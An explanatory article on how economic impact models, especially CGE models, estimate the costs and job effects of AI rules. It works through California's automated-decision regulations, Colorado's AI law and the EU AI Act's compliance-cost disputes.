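# Economic impact models in AI policy and structural breaks

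## What an economic impact model computes

An economic impact model represents all or part of an economy numerically. Governments use such models to estimate how a proposed rule would affect prices, output, jobs and incomes. The estimates go into a regulatory impact assessment, which officials prepare before adopting a rule to estimate its costs, benefits and wider effects. Economists have applied such models to taxes since the early 1970s and to trade agreements since the 1980s. Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) now go through these assessments too. When California's privacy regulator proposed rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions about people, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated that the state would have about 98,000 fewer full-time jobs in 2027 with the rules than without them.

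An economic impact model produces its figure through a series of estimates, most of which rely on past data. This causes few problems as long as firms and households keep behaving roughly as they did. AI may change which work needs people and which goods compete with one another. Economists call a lasting change of this kind a structural break.

### From a rule to a number

In a made-up example, households in a small economy spend $20 billion a year, $4 billion of it on an online service. A new rule requires the firms that sell the service to have staff review some of their automated decisions.

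Analysts begin by counting the firms that the rule covers. The rule sets thresholds, such as revenue or number of customers, but public statistics rarely sort firms by those criteria, so the count is an estimate. For example, they might estimate that the rule covers 10,000 firms.

They then work out the direct compliance cost, which is what regulated firms spend to meet the rule, before any wider effects. For a review duty, this is mostly hours multiplied by wages. At 400 hours a year and $100 an hour, each firm spends $40,000 a year and all firms together spend $400 million. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) divides such costs into adjustment costs (new equipment or working methods), administrative costs (reports and records) and charges such as fees, and it separates one-off costs from recurrent ones. Only additional costs count, so if an older law already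 requires half of the review work, the cost of the new rule includes only the other half.

Some assessments stop at a total of compliance costs. In its guidelines for economic analysis, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2024) accepts this where the regulated industry will go on producing about as much as before, in much the same way. Where buyers will react to higher prices, analysts need a partial equilibrium model, which works out supply and demand in one market or a few neighbouring ones. Where the effects spread through the whole economy, they need a general equilibrium model. Both models take the compliance estimate as an input, so an error in the number of firms or the hours per firm carries through to their results.

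A wider assessment also needs a baseline, the projected path of the economy without the rule. The European Commission tells analysts to compare a policy with the baseline at the future date, not with conditions today. Suppose employment would grow from 100 to 110 jobs by 2035 without the rule, and grows to 109 with it. The rule has reduced employment by one job in 110, although employment rose. This gap between the path with the rule and the baseline is called the policy deviation. The 98,000 Californian jobs are a gap of this kind between two growing paths, so they do not represent 98,000 dismissals.

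The modeller still has to enter the $400 million into the model, usually as a higher cost of production in the covered industry, and the result depends on how it is entered. Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016) describe a parallel problem in trade in *Quantitative Trade Models*. A tariff and a transport cost can raise a price by the same amount, but the tariff leaves revenue for somebody to spend, while the transport cost uses up resources, so cutting the transport cost brings the larger gain. Review hours resemble the transport cost because they take up labour that could have produced something else, while a regulatory fee resembles the tariff because it raises revenue.

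The analyst then solves the model with and without the extra cost and subtracts one result from the other. The UK tax authority, HMRC, runs a model of this type. It says the results indicate where the main effects fall and how large they are relative to one another, but warns that they "are not forecasts" (HMRC 2013).

### Inside a CGE model

HMRC's model and the Californian one are both computable general equilibrium (CGE) models, numerical models of a whole economy in which prices adjust until all markets clear. Each has a table of data, a set of equations and the modeller's decisions about what to hold fixed.

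The data are in a social accounting matrix, a table of who pays whom in an economy in one year. Each column lists what one group pays, and each row lists what one group receives. Every payment is somebody's income, so each group's row total must equal its column total. The matrix for the made-up economy is very small. Its amounts are in billions of dollars, and households supply all the labour and capital.

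| Received by (rows) / paid by (columns) | Service firms | Other firms | Households | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service firms | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Other firms | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Households | 4 | 16 | 0 | 20 |
| Total paid | 4 | 16 | 20 | |

A working matrix also includes firms' purchases from one another, taxes, saving, investment and foreign trade. HMRC's has up to 110 industries and 50 types of household.

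The equations describe how firms and households react when prices change. A production function gives the output that an industry gets from its labour, capital and materials, and a demand function gives what households buy at each set of prices. Both usually contain elasticities of substitution, which measure how readily firms or buyers switch between two things when their relative price changes. With an elasticity of 2, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of one thing cuts its quantity, relative to the other, by about 2 percent. Modellers arrange these choices in layers, or "nests". In HMRC's model, households divide their time between leisure and work that pays for consumption, divide consumption among goods, and divide each good between domestic and imported versions, with a separate elasticity at each layer.

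The bottom layer relies on the Armington assumption, which treats the same good from different countries or regions as imperfect substitutes with fixed preference weights. A car made in Germany and a car made in Japan, for example, count as different products. This lets a model reproduce the fact that countries both import and export the same kinds of goods. Kehoe and colleagues observe that it also makes the tendency to buy domestic goods a result of taste and technology in the model, even where trade barriers may be the real cause.

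Even with its equations and data, the model has more unknowns than it can solve for, so the modeller must choose which quantities to fix from outside and which the model will solve for. This choice, called the closure, can determine whether the model predicts any job losses from a rule. If the modeller fixes total employment and lets wages move, a costly rule lowers pay and leaves the number of jobs unchanged. If the modeller fixes the wage instead, the same rule reduces employment. HMRC's model falls between these two cases. People may choose to work less when wages fall, but everyone who looks for work finds it.

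Modellers can also reverse a closure. In *Forecasting with a CGE model*, Dixon and Rimmer (2009) put actual US household purchases from 1992 to 1998 into a model of the US economy and solved for the changes in taste that would explain them. In a policy run, they instead hold tastes fixed and solve for purchases.

Most of the remaining numbers come from calibration, which means setting a model's parameters so that it reproduces the data of a chosen base year. The modeller sets every base-year price to 1, so that a dollar of spending equals one unit of quantity, and then calculates the parameters from the matrix. If households spend $4 billion of their $20 billion total on the service, their preference weight for it is 0.2. Industries' weights for labour, capital and materials are calculated in the same way. The elasticities come from other sources, usually published statistical studies, because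 a single year of data covers only one set of prices and so can't show how people respond when prices change.

To project the economy forward, the modeller adds growth in population and total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined. Many baselines follow a balanced growth path, on which output and capital grow at the same steady rate and income shares stay constant. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of a tax or a rule, but it excludes from the start any technology that shifts income from workers to the owners of capital.

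### One price rise, three elasticities

The $400 million of review work equals 10 percent of the service's sales. Assume that the work grows in step with sales, that firms pass the whole cost on to customers, and that household income and all other prices stay the same. The standard demand function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, then gives the quantity of the service that households buy as

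quantity = income × 0.2 × p^(−σ) / (0.2 × p^(1−σ) + 0.8)

where p is the price of the service. In the base year p is 1, the denominator is 1 whatever the value of σ, and the quantity is exactly one fifth of income. Every elasticity therefore fits the base-year data perfectly. When p rises to 1.1, the results separate.

| Elasticity of substitution | Quantity of the service | Quantity of everything else | Share of budget spent on the service |
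|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5.6% | −1.0% | 20.8% |
| 1 | −9.1% | no change | 20.0% |
| 2 | −15.8% | +1.9% | 18.5% |

With an elasticity of 2, the service loses about 16 percent of its volume, and with 0.5 it loses about 6 percent. Whether other industries grow or shrink also depends on the elasticity, because households that switch easily spend more in those industries, while households that cannot switch pay the higher price and cut back elsewhere.

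The job estimates depend on the same assumptions. If 40,000 people work in the service and employment changes in proportion to output, the high elasticity implies about 6,300 lost jobs and the low one about 2,200. The rule also creates work for roughly 2,000 full-time reviewers, so the industry's total employment falls by more than 4,000 under the high elasticity and hardly changes under the low one.

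The total burden on society changes much less with the elasticity. EPA counts it as the compliance cost that firms incur plus the value of the output that buyers give up. At an elasticity of 2, lower sales reduce the cost of review to about $337 million, and the lost output adds about $32 million, for a total near $370 million. At 0.5, the two amounts are about $378 million and $11 million, for a total near $390 million. The totals differ by about 5 percent, while the fall in sales differs almost threefold. An assessment's estimate of overall cost can therefore be fairly robust while its job estimate, usually the figure that newspapers report, is fragile.

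Only evidence from periods when prices moved can narrow the range. Better base-year data would not, since every row used the same data. Kehoe and colleagues note that estimates of the Armington elasticity depend on the estimation method. HMRC concedes that the literature has reached no consensus on some parameters, and it presents its results as a range. The gap between results for different elasticities also widens sharply when the price change is larger than 10 percent.

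### Other models that produce similar figures

An input-output model uses the same records of purchases between industries but holds proportions and prices fixed. In the model, an industry that loses a tenth of its sales cuts all its purchases by a tenth, and nobody switches to alternatives. DJSIR, the industry department of the Australian state of Victoria, recommends it for initiatives that affect several markets but are too small to justify the expense of a CGE model. Economists build a macroeconometric model by statistically estimating equations from decades of data on the whole economy. It suits forecasting and, unlike a CGE model, comes with a margin of error.

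HMRC repeats the economist Robert Lucas's well-known 1976 criticism of macroeconometric models, that a new policy may change the relationships economists estimated under the old one. CGE modellers reply that their equations describe how firms and households make choices, and that these choices follow the same logic under any policy. This reply is partly right, but the preference weights and elasticities in those equations still come from past behaviour, so a new policy may change them too.

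### Shocks and structural breaks

An ordinary shock changes a model's inputs but not its structure. The European Commission asks analysts to keep "plausible surprise events" in mind when they draw up a baseline, and gives the example of a political conflict that drives up fuel prices. Even if nobody predicted the conflict, a modeller can enter the higher fuel price, keep the elasticities unchanged and get a usable answer.

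A structural break is a lasting change in the relations or parameters that a model treats as fixed. In the made-up economy, suppose an AI assistant arrives that can do most of what the online service does. Households now have a good alternative to the service, so the elasticity rises from 0.5 to 5. The same 10 percent price rise then cuts purchases of the service by about a third, while the assessment predicted 6 percent. The prediction would be wrong even if the analysts had counted the firms and hours correctly.

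The distinction between a shock and a structural break is less clear in practice. Tastes and technology change gradually even without a break. Dixon and Rimmer's model runs for the US, for example, showed households moving away from tobacco and towards cable television, and rapid technical progress in computers. Modellers can extrapolate gradual changes like these into a forecast, but the extrapolation fails when a break occurs. In the first year or two, a break and a temporary shock can look alike in the data. A fall in the price of AI services is a shock if firms respond as the old elasticities imply, and part of a break if it leads them to reorganise work in ways not seen in the old data.

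### Checking the answer afterwards

Ex post evaluation compares a prediction with what happened after the policy took effect. It is much easier for a baseline than for a policy deviation, because a baseline predicts things that statistical offices later publish, such as an industry's output. Dixon and Rimmer made forecasts for about 500 US commodities from 1998 to 2005 using only information available in 1998, and compared them with the outcomes. They then replaced their assumptions with the true values one group at a time, starting with the macroeconomic and energy figures, to find out which had caused the errors.

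Once a government adopts a rule, the published figures include its effects, so the baseline can no longer be observed. The difference between the two seldom matters, because most rules have small effects relative to the economy. Behnke and colleagues estimate the effect of Californian privacy law on jobs at less than half a percent of employment, and a forecast several years ahead can easily miss by more than that for unrelated reasons.

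For the same reason, no one can confirm or refute the 98,000 from the employment figures. To test a deviation, an evaluator has to estimate what the economy would have been like without the rule, typically by comparing covered firms with similar firms just below the legal threshold or in another state. This can work well for compliance spending, but it works badly for the economy-wide effects that governments build CGE models to capture, because changes in prices and wages and diverted customers reach the comparison firms too. In *Validation in Computable General Equilibrium Modeling*, Dixon and Rimmer (2013) set out what users of such models may ask of the people who supply them, including sound computation, current data and consistency with history. Their statistical tests mainly check whether a model reproduces the past and whether its baselines match what happened.

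## An AI rule in a CGE model: California's automated-decision regulations

The figure of 98,000 Californian jobs is for a package of privacy rules, only part of which covers automated decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency proposed annual cybersecurity audits, written risk assessments before a firm uses personal data in sensitive ways, and changes to its existing rules. The part closest to AI applies to firms that use software to profile people extensively or to make significant decisions about them, such as those on loans, housing or jobs. It also applies to firms that train certain systems on personal data. These firms must give notice, let people opt out unless an exception applies and, in most cases, explain on request how the software was applied to them.

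### Where the $3.5 billion comes from

Behnke and colleagues estimate the first-year cost to Californian firms at $3.5 billion. Cybersecurity audits account for 59 percent of this and the automated-decision rules for 24 percent.

| Part of the package | Firms | First-year cost | Yearly cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | 25,167 | $2.05 billion | $308–615 million |
| Automated decisions | 13,082–52,326 | $835 million | $125–250 million |
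| Updates to existing rules | 52,326 | $369 million | none |
| Risk assessments | 13,082–52,326 | $207 million | $31–62 million |

The estimated cost of an audit is $56,250 to $362,500 per firm, depending on revenue, with a discount for firms that already use a security standard. Complying with the automated-decision rules is estimated to take 240 to 360 hours of a software developer's time, or about $22,000 to $33,000 per firm.

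They had no data on how many of the 52,326 firms under the state's privacy law use automated decisions in the ways the rules cover, so they averaged the costs for 25, 50 and 100 percent of those firms. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic Assessment*, published a month earlier, included every firm and gave a preliminary cost of $1.43 billion. The cost per firm barely changed between the two documents, so the averaging lowered the total by about $600 million.

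If job losses are proportional to cost, the automated-decision rules account for about 24,000 of the 98,000 jobs and the audits for about 58,000. This split is rough, but attributing all 98,000 to AI regulation in California overstates the official estimate about fourfold.

### From costs to jobs

The team entered the costs into BEAR, a CGE model of California named after the consultancy behind the assessment, Berkeley Economic Advising and Research. In 2027, the first year, investment is $31 billion below the baseline, output is $50 billion below it and gross state product (GSP) is $27 billion below it. Output counts all sales, including those between firms, while GSP counts only the value each firm adds.

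The losses later turn into gains as compliance costs drop to between 15 and 30 percent of their first-year level and benefits grow from $1.5 billion in 2027 to $66.3 billion in 2036. The California Department of Finance (2024), which reviews such assessments, lists the results for 2036 as 241,000 more jobs, about $280 billion more GSP and $257 billion more investment than in the baseline.

In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary*, benefits already exceed costs in 2028 ($2.2 billion against $900 million) and exceed them by more in 2030 ($5.1 billion against $800 million). Yet the job loss keeps growing until 2030, when it reaches 126,000. Behnke and colleagues call this a lagged response. A lag is plausible because investment lost in 2027 leaves firms with less equipment in later years, but the size of the job loss then depends on whether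 the $31 billion figure is right.

### What the technical appendix fixes

The baseline in BEAR follows a balanced growth path. The modellers hold the ratio of productivity-adjusted labour to capital constant and choose efficiency growth to match official forecasts for the state. They keep efficiency at its baseline values when they simulate the rule. The simulated rule can therefore change how much capital California accumulates, but it can't speed up or slow down technical progress.

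Firms and households in the model are myopic, meaning they decide each year as if current prices and quantities would last. A firm that faces a large cost in 2027 doesn't expect it to shrink in 2028. Production responds slowly to price changes because firms can rearrange new equipment more easily than old.

The model combines 534 sectors into 50. Behnke and colleagues report sector results for broad categories, mainly information and finance. If a firm under the rules loses customers to a rival in the same category, the rival's gain offsets the firm's loss and the results show neither.

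The age of the data is unclear. The main text describes a model calibrated to 2022 data, but the appendix describes a social accounting matrix for 2012, a simulation from 2015 to 2050, a table for 2013 and share ownership figures from 2009. The appendix also discusses emissions fees and free permits, so much of its text probably comes from earlier work on climate policy. Even the 2022 data come from before most firms had used generative AI.

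### Can the model's structure explain the investment loss?

The investment loss is about nine times the direct cost, or about 15 times the cost net of the $1.5 billion in first-year benefits. Behnke and colleagues explain that compliance costs cut profit margins, so firms invest less.

The closure in their appendix works differently. Total investment equals total saving, which consists of household saving, the government's balance and money from outside the state. The modellers fix the last two, so investment can fall only if households save less. Households receive all income, including profits, and divide it between consumption and saving. If GSP falls by $27 billion and households save a fifth of their income, saving falls by about $5 billion, far less than the $31 billion fall in investment. Investment also falls by more than GSP does, so consumption, government spending and net exports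 together would have to rise by $4 billion in a year when incomes are falling.

The loss of GSP is also hard to derive from the appendix, where the amounts of labour and capital available in a given year are "usually predetermined". If both are fixed and prices clear all markets, employment should hardly change, and compliance work costs the economy roughly the $3.5 billion of resources it uses, plus something for disruption elsewhere. Losses could be larger if wages failed to adjust, but the appendix mentions "adjustment rigidities" without specifying how wages behave.

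One possible explanation is that firms invest according to expected profits and myopically expect the $3.5 billion cost to recur every year forever. At a 10 percent discount rate, those costs have a present value of $35 billion, close to the reported fall in investment. The appendix has a short passage on firms' investment decisions, which it attributes to the approach of the economist Lawrence Goulder and co-authors, but it does not explain how this fits the saving rule. The proposed mechanism is therefore only a guess. If it is correct, most of the loss comes from firms expecting the initial cost to persist, although the assessment's own figures show costs dropping by about three quarters in the second year.

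The California Department of Finance accepted the general method but asked the agency to justify the swing in investment from 5.5 percent below the baseline in 2027 to nearly 36 percent above it in 2036. It also compared the changes in GSP with the changes in state tax revenue. GSP has historically been about 16 times state tax revenue, but in the assessment the change in GSP is about 10 times the change in revenue until 2031 and 46 times by 2036. The ratio should have stayed much steadier, because Behnke and colleagues assumed constant average tax rates. The department also asked for job effects by industry, because the rules fall mostly on information and professional services, which employ about a tenth of the state's workers.

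The ratio of GSP change to job change jumps similarly, from about $276,000 of GSP lost per job lost in 2027 to about $1.2 million gained per job gained in 2036.

### The cybercrime forecast behind the gains

Behnke and colleagues put a dollar value on only one benefit, a reduction in cybercrime, which they credit to the audits and risk assessments. They found no data for valuing less discrimination or more control over personal information, so in the model the automated-decision rules have costs but no benefits.

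They started from the losses that Californians reported to the FBI between 2016 and 2023 for seven crimes, including email fraud against businesses, data breaches and ransomware. They extrapolated these losses to $105.2 billion in 2036. They then multiplied by five, because the FBI had found that only about 20 percent of the victims of one ransomware group, Hive, reported the crime. Finally, they assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6 percent of the losses:

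$105.2 billion × 5 × 0.126 = $66.3 billion

*Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* (Genest and Williams, 2024) points out an arithmetical error in the extrapolation. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, commissioned the review, but anyone can check this point. Reported losses from business email fraud grew about 4.6-fold from 2016 to 2023, or 24 percent a year compounded. Behnke and colleagues instead divided the total percentage increase by eight, which gave 45 percent a year, and then compounded that rate to project future losses. At that rate, losses would have grown thirteenfold from 2016 to 2023.

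With corrected growth rates, Genest and Williams get reported losses of $9.2 billion in 2036 instead of $105.2 billion. They put the resulting benefit at $6.7 billion, but applying the assessment's multipliers to $9.2 billion gives $5.8 billion.

The correction removes about nine tenths of the benefit, but it doesn't by itself make the rules a net loss. Direct costs in 2036 would be about $0.5 billion if they had fallen to 15 percent of their first-year level. Even without the fivefold increase for unreported crime, a 12.6 percent reduction in losses would be worth about $1.2 billion. Whether the rules have a net benefit therefore depends mainly on the 12.6 percent figure. To cover their direct costs in 2036, the rules need to prevent only about 1 percent of losses with the fivefold increase, or about 5 percent without it.

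The evidence for 12.6 percent is thin. In a 2023 IBM survey, organisations with a high level of non-compliance with existing rules had data breaches that cost 12.6 percent more than the average breach. Behnke and colleagues applied this gap to all seven crimes. Genest and Williams object that a new rule doesn't make firms comply with the old ones. They add that a study in the assessment's own bibliography found no evidence that strong cybersecurity audits led to fewer successful attacks. This weakens the case for any particular percentage, but it doesn't establish that the audits would prevent nothing.

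The forecast also leaves out how firms would react to rising crime. After the fivefold increase, the uncorrected baseline implies losses of more than $500 billion in 2036. Genest and Williams argue that firms facing losses on that scale would strengthen their defences with or without a rule.

AI could push losses above or below the trend. Criminals can use it to write convincing fraudulent emails and find flaws in software, and firms can use it to detect fraud and repair those flaws. If losses from email fraud grow by 34 percent a year from 2027 instead of 24 percent, they will be twice as large in 2036 as they would have been at 24 percent. If they grow by 14 percent, they will be about half as large. AI could also change how much an audit prevents, since the 12.6 percent figure reflects the attacks and defences of the early 2020s.

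### Costs the assessment leaves out

Genest and Williams also argue that the $3.5 billion estimate is too low. Behnke and colleagues used hourly wages without employer contributions to pensions and health insurance, and adding 30 percent to cover these would raise the estimate by about $1 billion. They also left out firms with no physical presence in California, because they read state law as requiring only an estimate of costs to Californian enterprises. Genest and Williams reply that some of these firms would leave the Californian market, which would raise prices and reduce choice for the state's consumers.

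Genest and Williams's most important objection is that the assessment counts the cost of building an opt-out form but not the cost of keeping a separate process, usually with human staff, for everyone who opts out. They don't estimate this cost. They cite a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise world output by 7 percent over ten years, which for California would mean about $400 billion a year by 2036. If the rules held back a twentieth of that gain, the cost would be $20 billion a year, several times the corrected benefit. Neither side has evidence on what fraction would be lost, and the BEAR model can't be used to estimate it because the model holds efficiency fixed when the rule changes.

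They also found that Behnke and colleagues treat costs and benefits inconsistently. Behnke and colleagues reason that existing law already requires most of the work in a risk assessment, so they attribute only 120 hours per firm to the new rule. Yet they attribute to the new rules a full 12.6 percent cut in cybercrime at every firm that has to carry out an audit or a risk assessment. If most of the work is already under way, some of the benefit should be in the baseline too.

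Genest and Williams conclude that job losses would be at least double the official estimate, but they ran no model to get this figure.

Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, questioned the number of hours needed for compliance. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate how long the work would take.

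| First-year hours per firm | Risk assessments | Automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Behnke and colleagues | 120 | 240–360 |
| ChatGPT | 90–250 | 80–300 |
| Claude and Grok | 400–580 | 450–730 |

All three chatbots also gave higher figures than the assessment for the years after the first. This is only weak evidence that the official hours are too low. Rinehart didn't test the chatbots against hours that firms had recorded, and their answers differ from one another as much as from the official figure. The chatbots may also have counted the whole job, whereas Behnke and colleagues counted only the work that existing law doesn't already require.

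Rinehart's ten-year totals are unreliable for a different reason. Rinehart uses the assessment's numbers to estimate that the risk assessments will cost $4–7 billion and the automated-decision rules $18–28 billion. But the yearly costs in the assessment add up to about $0.5–0.8 billion and $2–3 billion, so Rinehart's totals are about nine times too high. The comparison of hours doesn't depend on these totals.

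### The figures for the final rule

The California Privacy Protection Agency revised its estimates before it completed the rules in 2025. The new figures are in its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, a standard form that the agency signed in August 2025 and the Department of Finance signed in September.

| | August 2024 assessment | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2027–2036 | 2028–2037 |
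| Cost over ten years | about $10 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Benefits over ten years | about $186 billion | $282 billion |
| Benefits in the first year | $1.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Benefits in the last year | $66.3 billion | $111 billion |
| Jobs in the first year | −98,000 | −92,000 |
| Jobs in the last year | +241,000 | +358,000 |

The ten-year cost fell by about half, but the first-year job loss fell by only 6 percent. The form has no total for first-year costs, so readers can't tell whether those costs fell less or the model responds to them differently.

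The agency didn't lower its forecast of avoided cybercrime after the Chamber's objection. Benefits grow by about 52 percent a year in the August 2024 version and by about 69 percent in the final version, where the last year accounts for almost two fifths of the ten-year total.

The form also compares the final rule with two rejected alternatives. The less stringent one, which would have reached fewer firms, costs $7.8 billion, more than the rule. The more stringent one has benefits of $186 billion, $96 billion less than the rule. The agency probably re-estimated the adopted rule and left the alternatives at their 2024 values. The $186 billion matches the ten-year benefit in the August 2024 assessment, where the proposal and the more stringent alternative had identical benefits. The comparison therefore can't support choosing the rule over the alternatives.

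### Colorado's AI law

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 is closer to a pure AI law. It requires developers and users of high-risk AI systems to guard against discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, credit, housing and healthcare. Users must assess their systems every year, tell people when AI is involved in a decision and let them appeal.

Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025), in *Unintended Costs*, estimated the effects with a commercial regional model from REMI. They describe it as a dynamic multiplier system, which traces how a change in one industry spreads to others. They assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1 percent for firms that use AI in finance, housing, healthcare, education, insurance and legal services. Under that assumption, the estimated losses in 2030 were roughly 40,000 jobs, more than $4 billion of GSP and nearly $7 billion of output.

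Colorado would lose 40,000 of its roughly 3 million jobs, or more than 1 percent, while California would lose less than half a percent. The difference is little evidence of how the two laws compare, because Young and colleagues chose the 1 percent cost increase to show the effect of even a small increase and didn't estimate it from the law's requirements. If job losses in the model are roughly proportional to the cost increase, a 0.1 percent increase would mean losing about 4,000 jobs.

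The other results also vary with the inputs. Modelling only the work of complying with the rules on AI in personnel decisions gave a loss of 1,480 jobs. The loss was as high as 30,359 jobs for developers and the wider technology sector, and for users of AI it was 27 times the personnel-decisions figure.

Young and colleagues mostly leave out effects on consumers, so their model includes the law's costs but not the value of any discrimination it prevents. Employment can therefore only fall in their model, as it would in California's results without the cybercrime forecast.

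The Common Sense Institute, which published the study, describes itself as a "leading voice for free enterprise" and says that business and community leaders founded it. Its description in the study lists no donors, so readers can't tell from it whether firms under the law helped pay for the estimate. Whoever paid for it, readers can challenge the 1 percent assumption and replace it with a cost based on the hours of work the law would require and the wages for those hours.

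## Estimating which firms and systems a rule covers

Every assessment needs the number of firms or products that must comply, and assessors often have to guess, as the consultants did for automated decisions in California. The European Union had even less information when it drafted its AI Act. The Act places most of its duties on high-risk AI systems, meaning AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or AI used for certain purposes, such as hiring staff or deciding university admissions. Nobody had a list of such systems, and in 2021 legislators had not yet settled which uses would count.

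### The European Commission's 2021 estimate

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) accompanied the first draft of the Act. Its cost figures came from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Commission had ordered from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. Renda and colleagues estimated the number of AI systems from spending on AI. They took two market forecasts of world spending in 2025 and assigned 22 percent of each to the EU, its share of the AI software market. They divided each result by €170,000, their figure for the average cost of developing a system, and assumed that one system in ten would be high-risk.

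| EU in 2025 | Lower forecast | Upper forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI | €31.7 billion | €66.3 billion |
| AI systems, at €170,000 each | 186,000 | 390,000 |
| High-risk systems, at 10 percent | 18,600 | 39,000 |
| Compliance cost, at €18,629 each | €347 million | €726 million |

The cost per system covers five requirements: suitable training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. Renda and colleagues first put it at €29,277 a year. They then deducted 36 percent for work that firms would do anyway or learn to do faster, which left €18,629.

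The European Commission used a lower unit cost of €6,000 to €7,000 per system, after a similar deduction. It counted only the first three requirements, because careful developers already test their systems for accuracy and because human oversight falls on the user. It assumed that 5 to 15 percent of systems would be high-risk and estimated a total of €100 million to €500 million in 2025, plus about €100 million for outside checks on the few systems that would need them. If the Act had covered every AI system, the compliance cost would have been about €3 billion.

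Both shares are guesses. Renda and colleagues wrote that "the actual proportion is unknown" and would depend on the definition of high risk. They added that firms would respond to the law, so the share depends partly on the rule itself. For example, a company that sells office software might drop a feature that ranks job applicants. The spending forecasts are also weak. One dates from 2018 and the other from 2020, they differ by a factor of two, and market analysts don't agree on what counts as AI.

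The method counts systems rather than firms, which matters for costs that a firm pays once, however many systems it sells. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. Renda and colleagues estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it €71,400 a year. The Commission left these costs out of its total. According to the WIRED article *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), its staff argued that most companies making AI already had such procedures and that including the cost would be "misleading". Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, objected that start-ups and small firms would have to build theirs from scratch.

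Neither side knew how many firms were in that position. If one in ten of the 39,000 high-risk systems came from a different firm without such procedures, setting up the procedures would cost those firms €750 million to €1.3 billion in total, more than the upper estimate for all the other requirements in 2025.

### How the same figures produced €31 billion

In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, published three months after the proposal, Mueller (2021) estimated that the act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington.

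CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from the original study's researchers, says that Mueller probably applied their cost per system, 17 percent of €170,000, to all spending on AI. Their yearly figures support this explanation. Their upper projection for the EU totals €31.3 billion for 2021 to 2025 if every AI system is covered and nothing is deducted for existing practice. The total falls to €2.4 billion if 10 percent of systems are covered and the deduction is included. Coverage accounts for a factor of 10 in this thirteenfold gap, and the deduction for a factor of about 1.3.

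Mueller also argued that sectors making up about 35 percent of the economy, including education, finance and health, were high-risk. CEPS answered that the Act covers particular uses within a sector. In education, for instance, it covers systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but not programs that plan timetables. Even if 35 percent of AI spending had been high-risk, the five-year total would have been about €11 billion.

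Mueller said in the WIRED article that the €31 billion estimate accounted for quality management systems, and that the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would count as high-risk. The second point is correct. The estimate is not credible for the 2021 draft because it treats nearly all AI as high-risk, but Mueller's critics had no measurement of the true share either.

### Errors in coverage and errors in unit cost

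The structure of the calculation is simple:

total cost = number of AI systems × share covered × cost per system

A 10 percent error in any of the three numbers changes the total by 10 percent, so each matters according to how far wrong it is likely to be. The table applies the shares and unit costs from the 2021 dispute to the upper count of 390,000 systems. The amounts are in millions of euros for 2025.

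| Share of systems covered | €6,500 per system (Commission) | €18,629 per system (study, after deduction) | €29,277 per system (study, before deduction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 127 | 363 | 571 |
| 10 percent | 253 | 726 | 1,141 |
| 15 percent | 380 | 1,089 | 1,712 |
| 35 percent | 887 | 2,541 | 3,994 |

Changing the unit cost raises the total by a factor of up to 4.5, and changing the share raises it by a factor of up to 7, so an assessment that gets both wrong in the same direction can be off by a factor of about 30. Using the lower market forecast would halve every total.

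Analysts can reduce an error in unit cost more easily than an error in coverage. They can ask 20 firms to log the hours they spend on a similar task, and some of the overestimates and underestimates will cancel out. The Commission could not have used a survey in 2021 to find out what share of systems would be high-risk in 2025, because that depended on a list that legislators were still negotiating and on products that firms had not yet built. An error in coverage can also make a CGE model raise prices in the wrong industry, for example if analysts expect the covered systems to be mostly in banking and they turn out to be mostly in manufacturing.

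### General-purpose models in the assessment

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks, and other firms build products on them. The European Commission's 2021 figures include no costs for the developers of these models, because all five policy options it compared attach duties to AI applications. The Commission noted at the time that most AI systems were still rule-based, meaning they followed instructions written by programmers.

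Renda and colleagues saw part of the problem. They described a company that buys an AI system from another firm, retrains it on its own data and puts it into a product. They could not say which firm would have to prove compliance, and thought an inspector would probably need to see both sets of training data. They also said their estimate was limited by the difficulty of predicting whether businesses would use pre-trained systems or develop their own. But they treated this as uncertainty about the cost of applications, and did not estimate the number of pre-trained models or the cost of duties on them.

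Legislators added those duties later. In December 2022, a few days after ChatGPT's release, the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, proposed extending some requirements to general-purpose systems. It wanted the Commission to consult and carry out a detailed impact assessment before the requirements applied. The European Parliament proposed direct duties for developers of large models in June 2023, and the two institutions agreed on the current rules that December. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for models began to apply a year later. Neither the Commission nor the legislators appear to have published a cost estimate for these duties during this process.

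All developers of general-purpose models must document them, summarise their training data, follow EU copyright law and give information to the firms that build on them. Developers of the most heavily trained models face stricter duties. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), written for ITIF, cites a count of 12 developers whose models have probably reached that level, seven of them American and one European. These 12 would each have to spend about €29 million per year to match even the lower 2021 estimate of €347 million.

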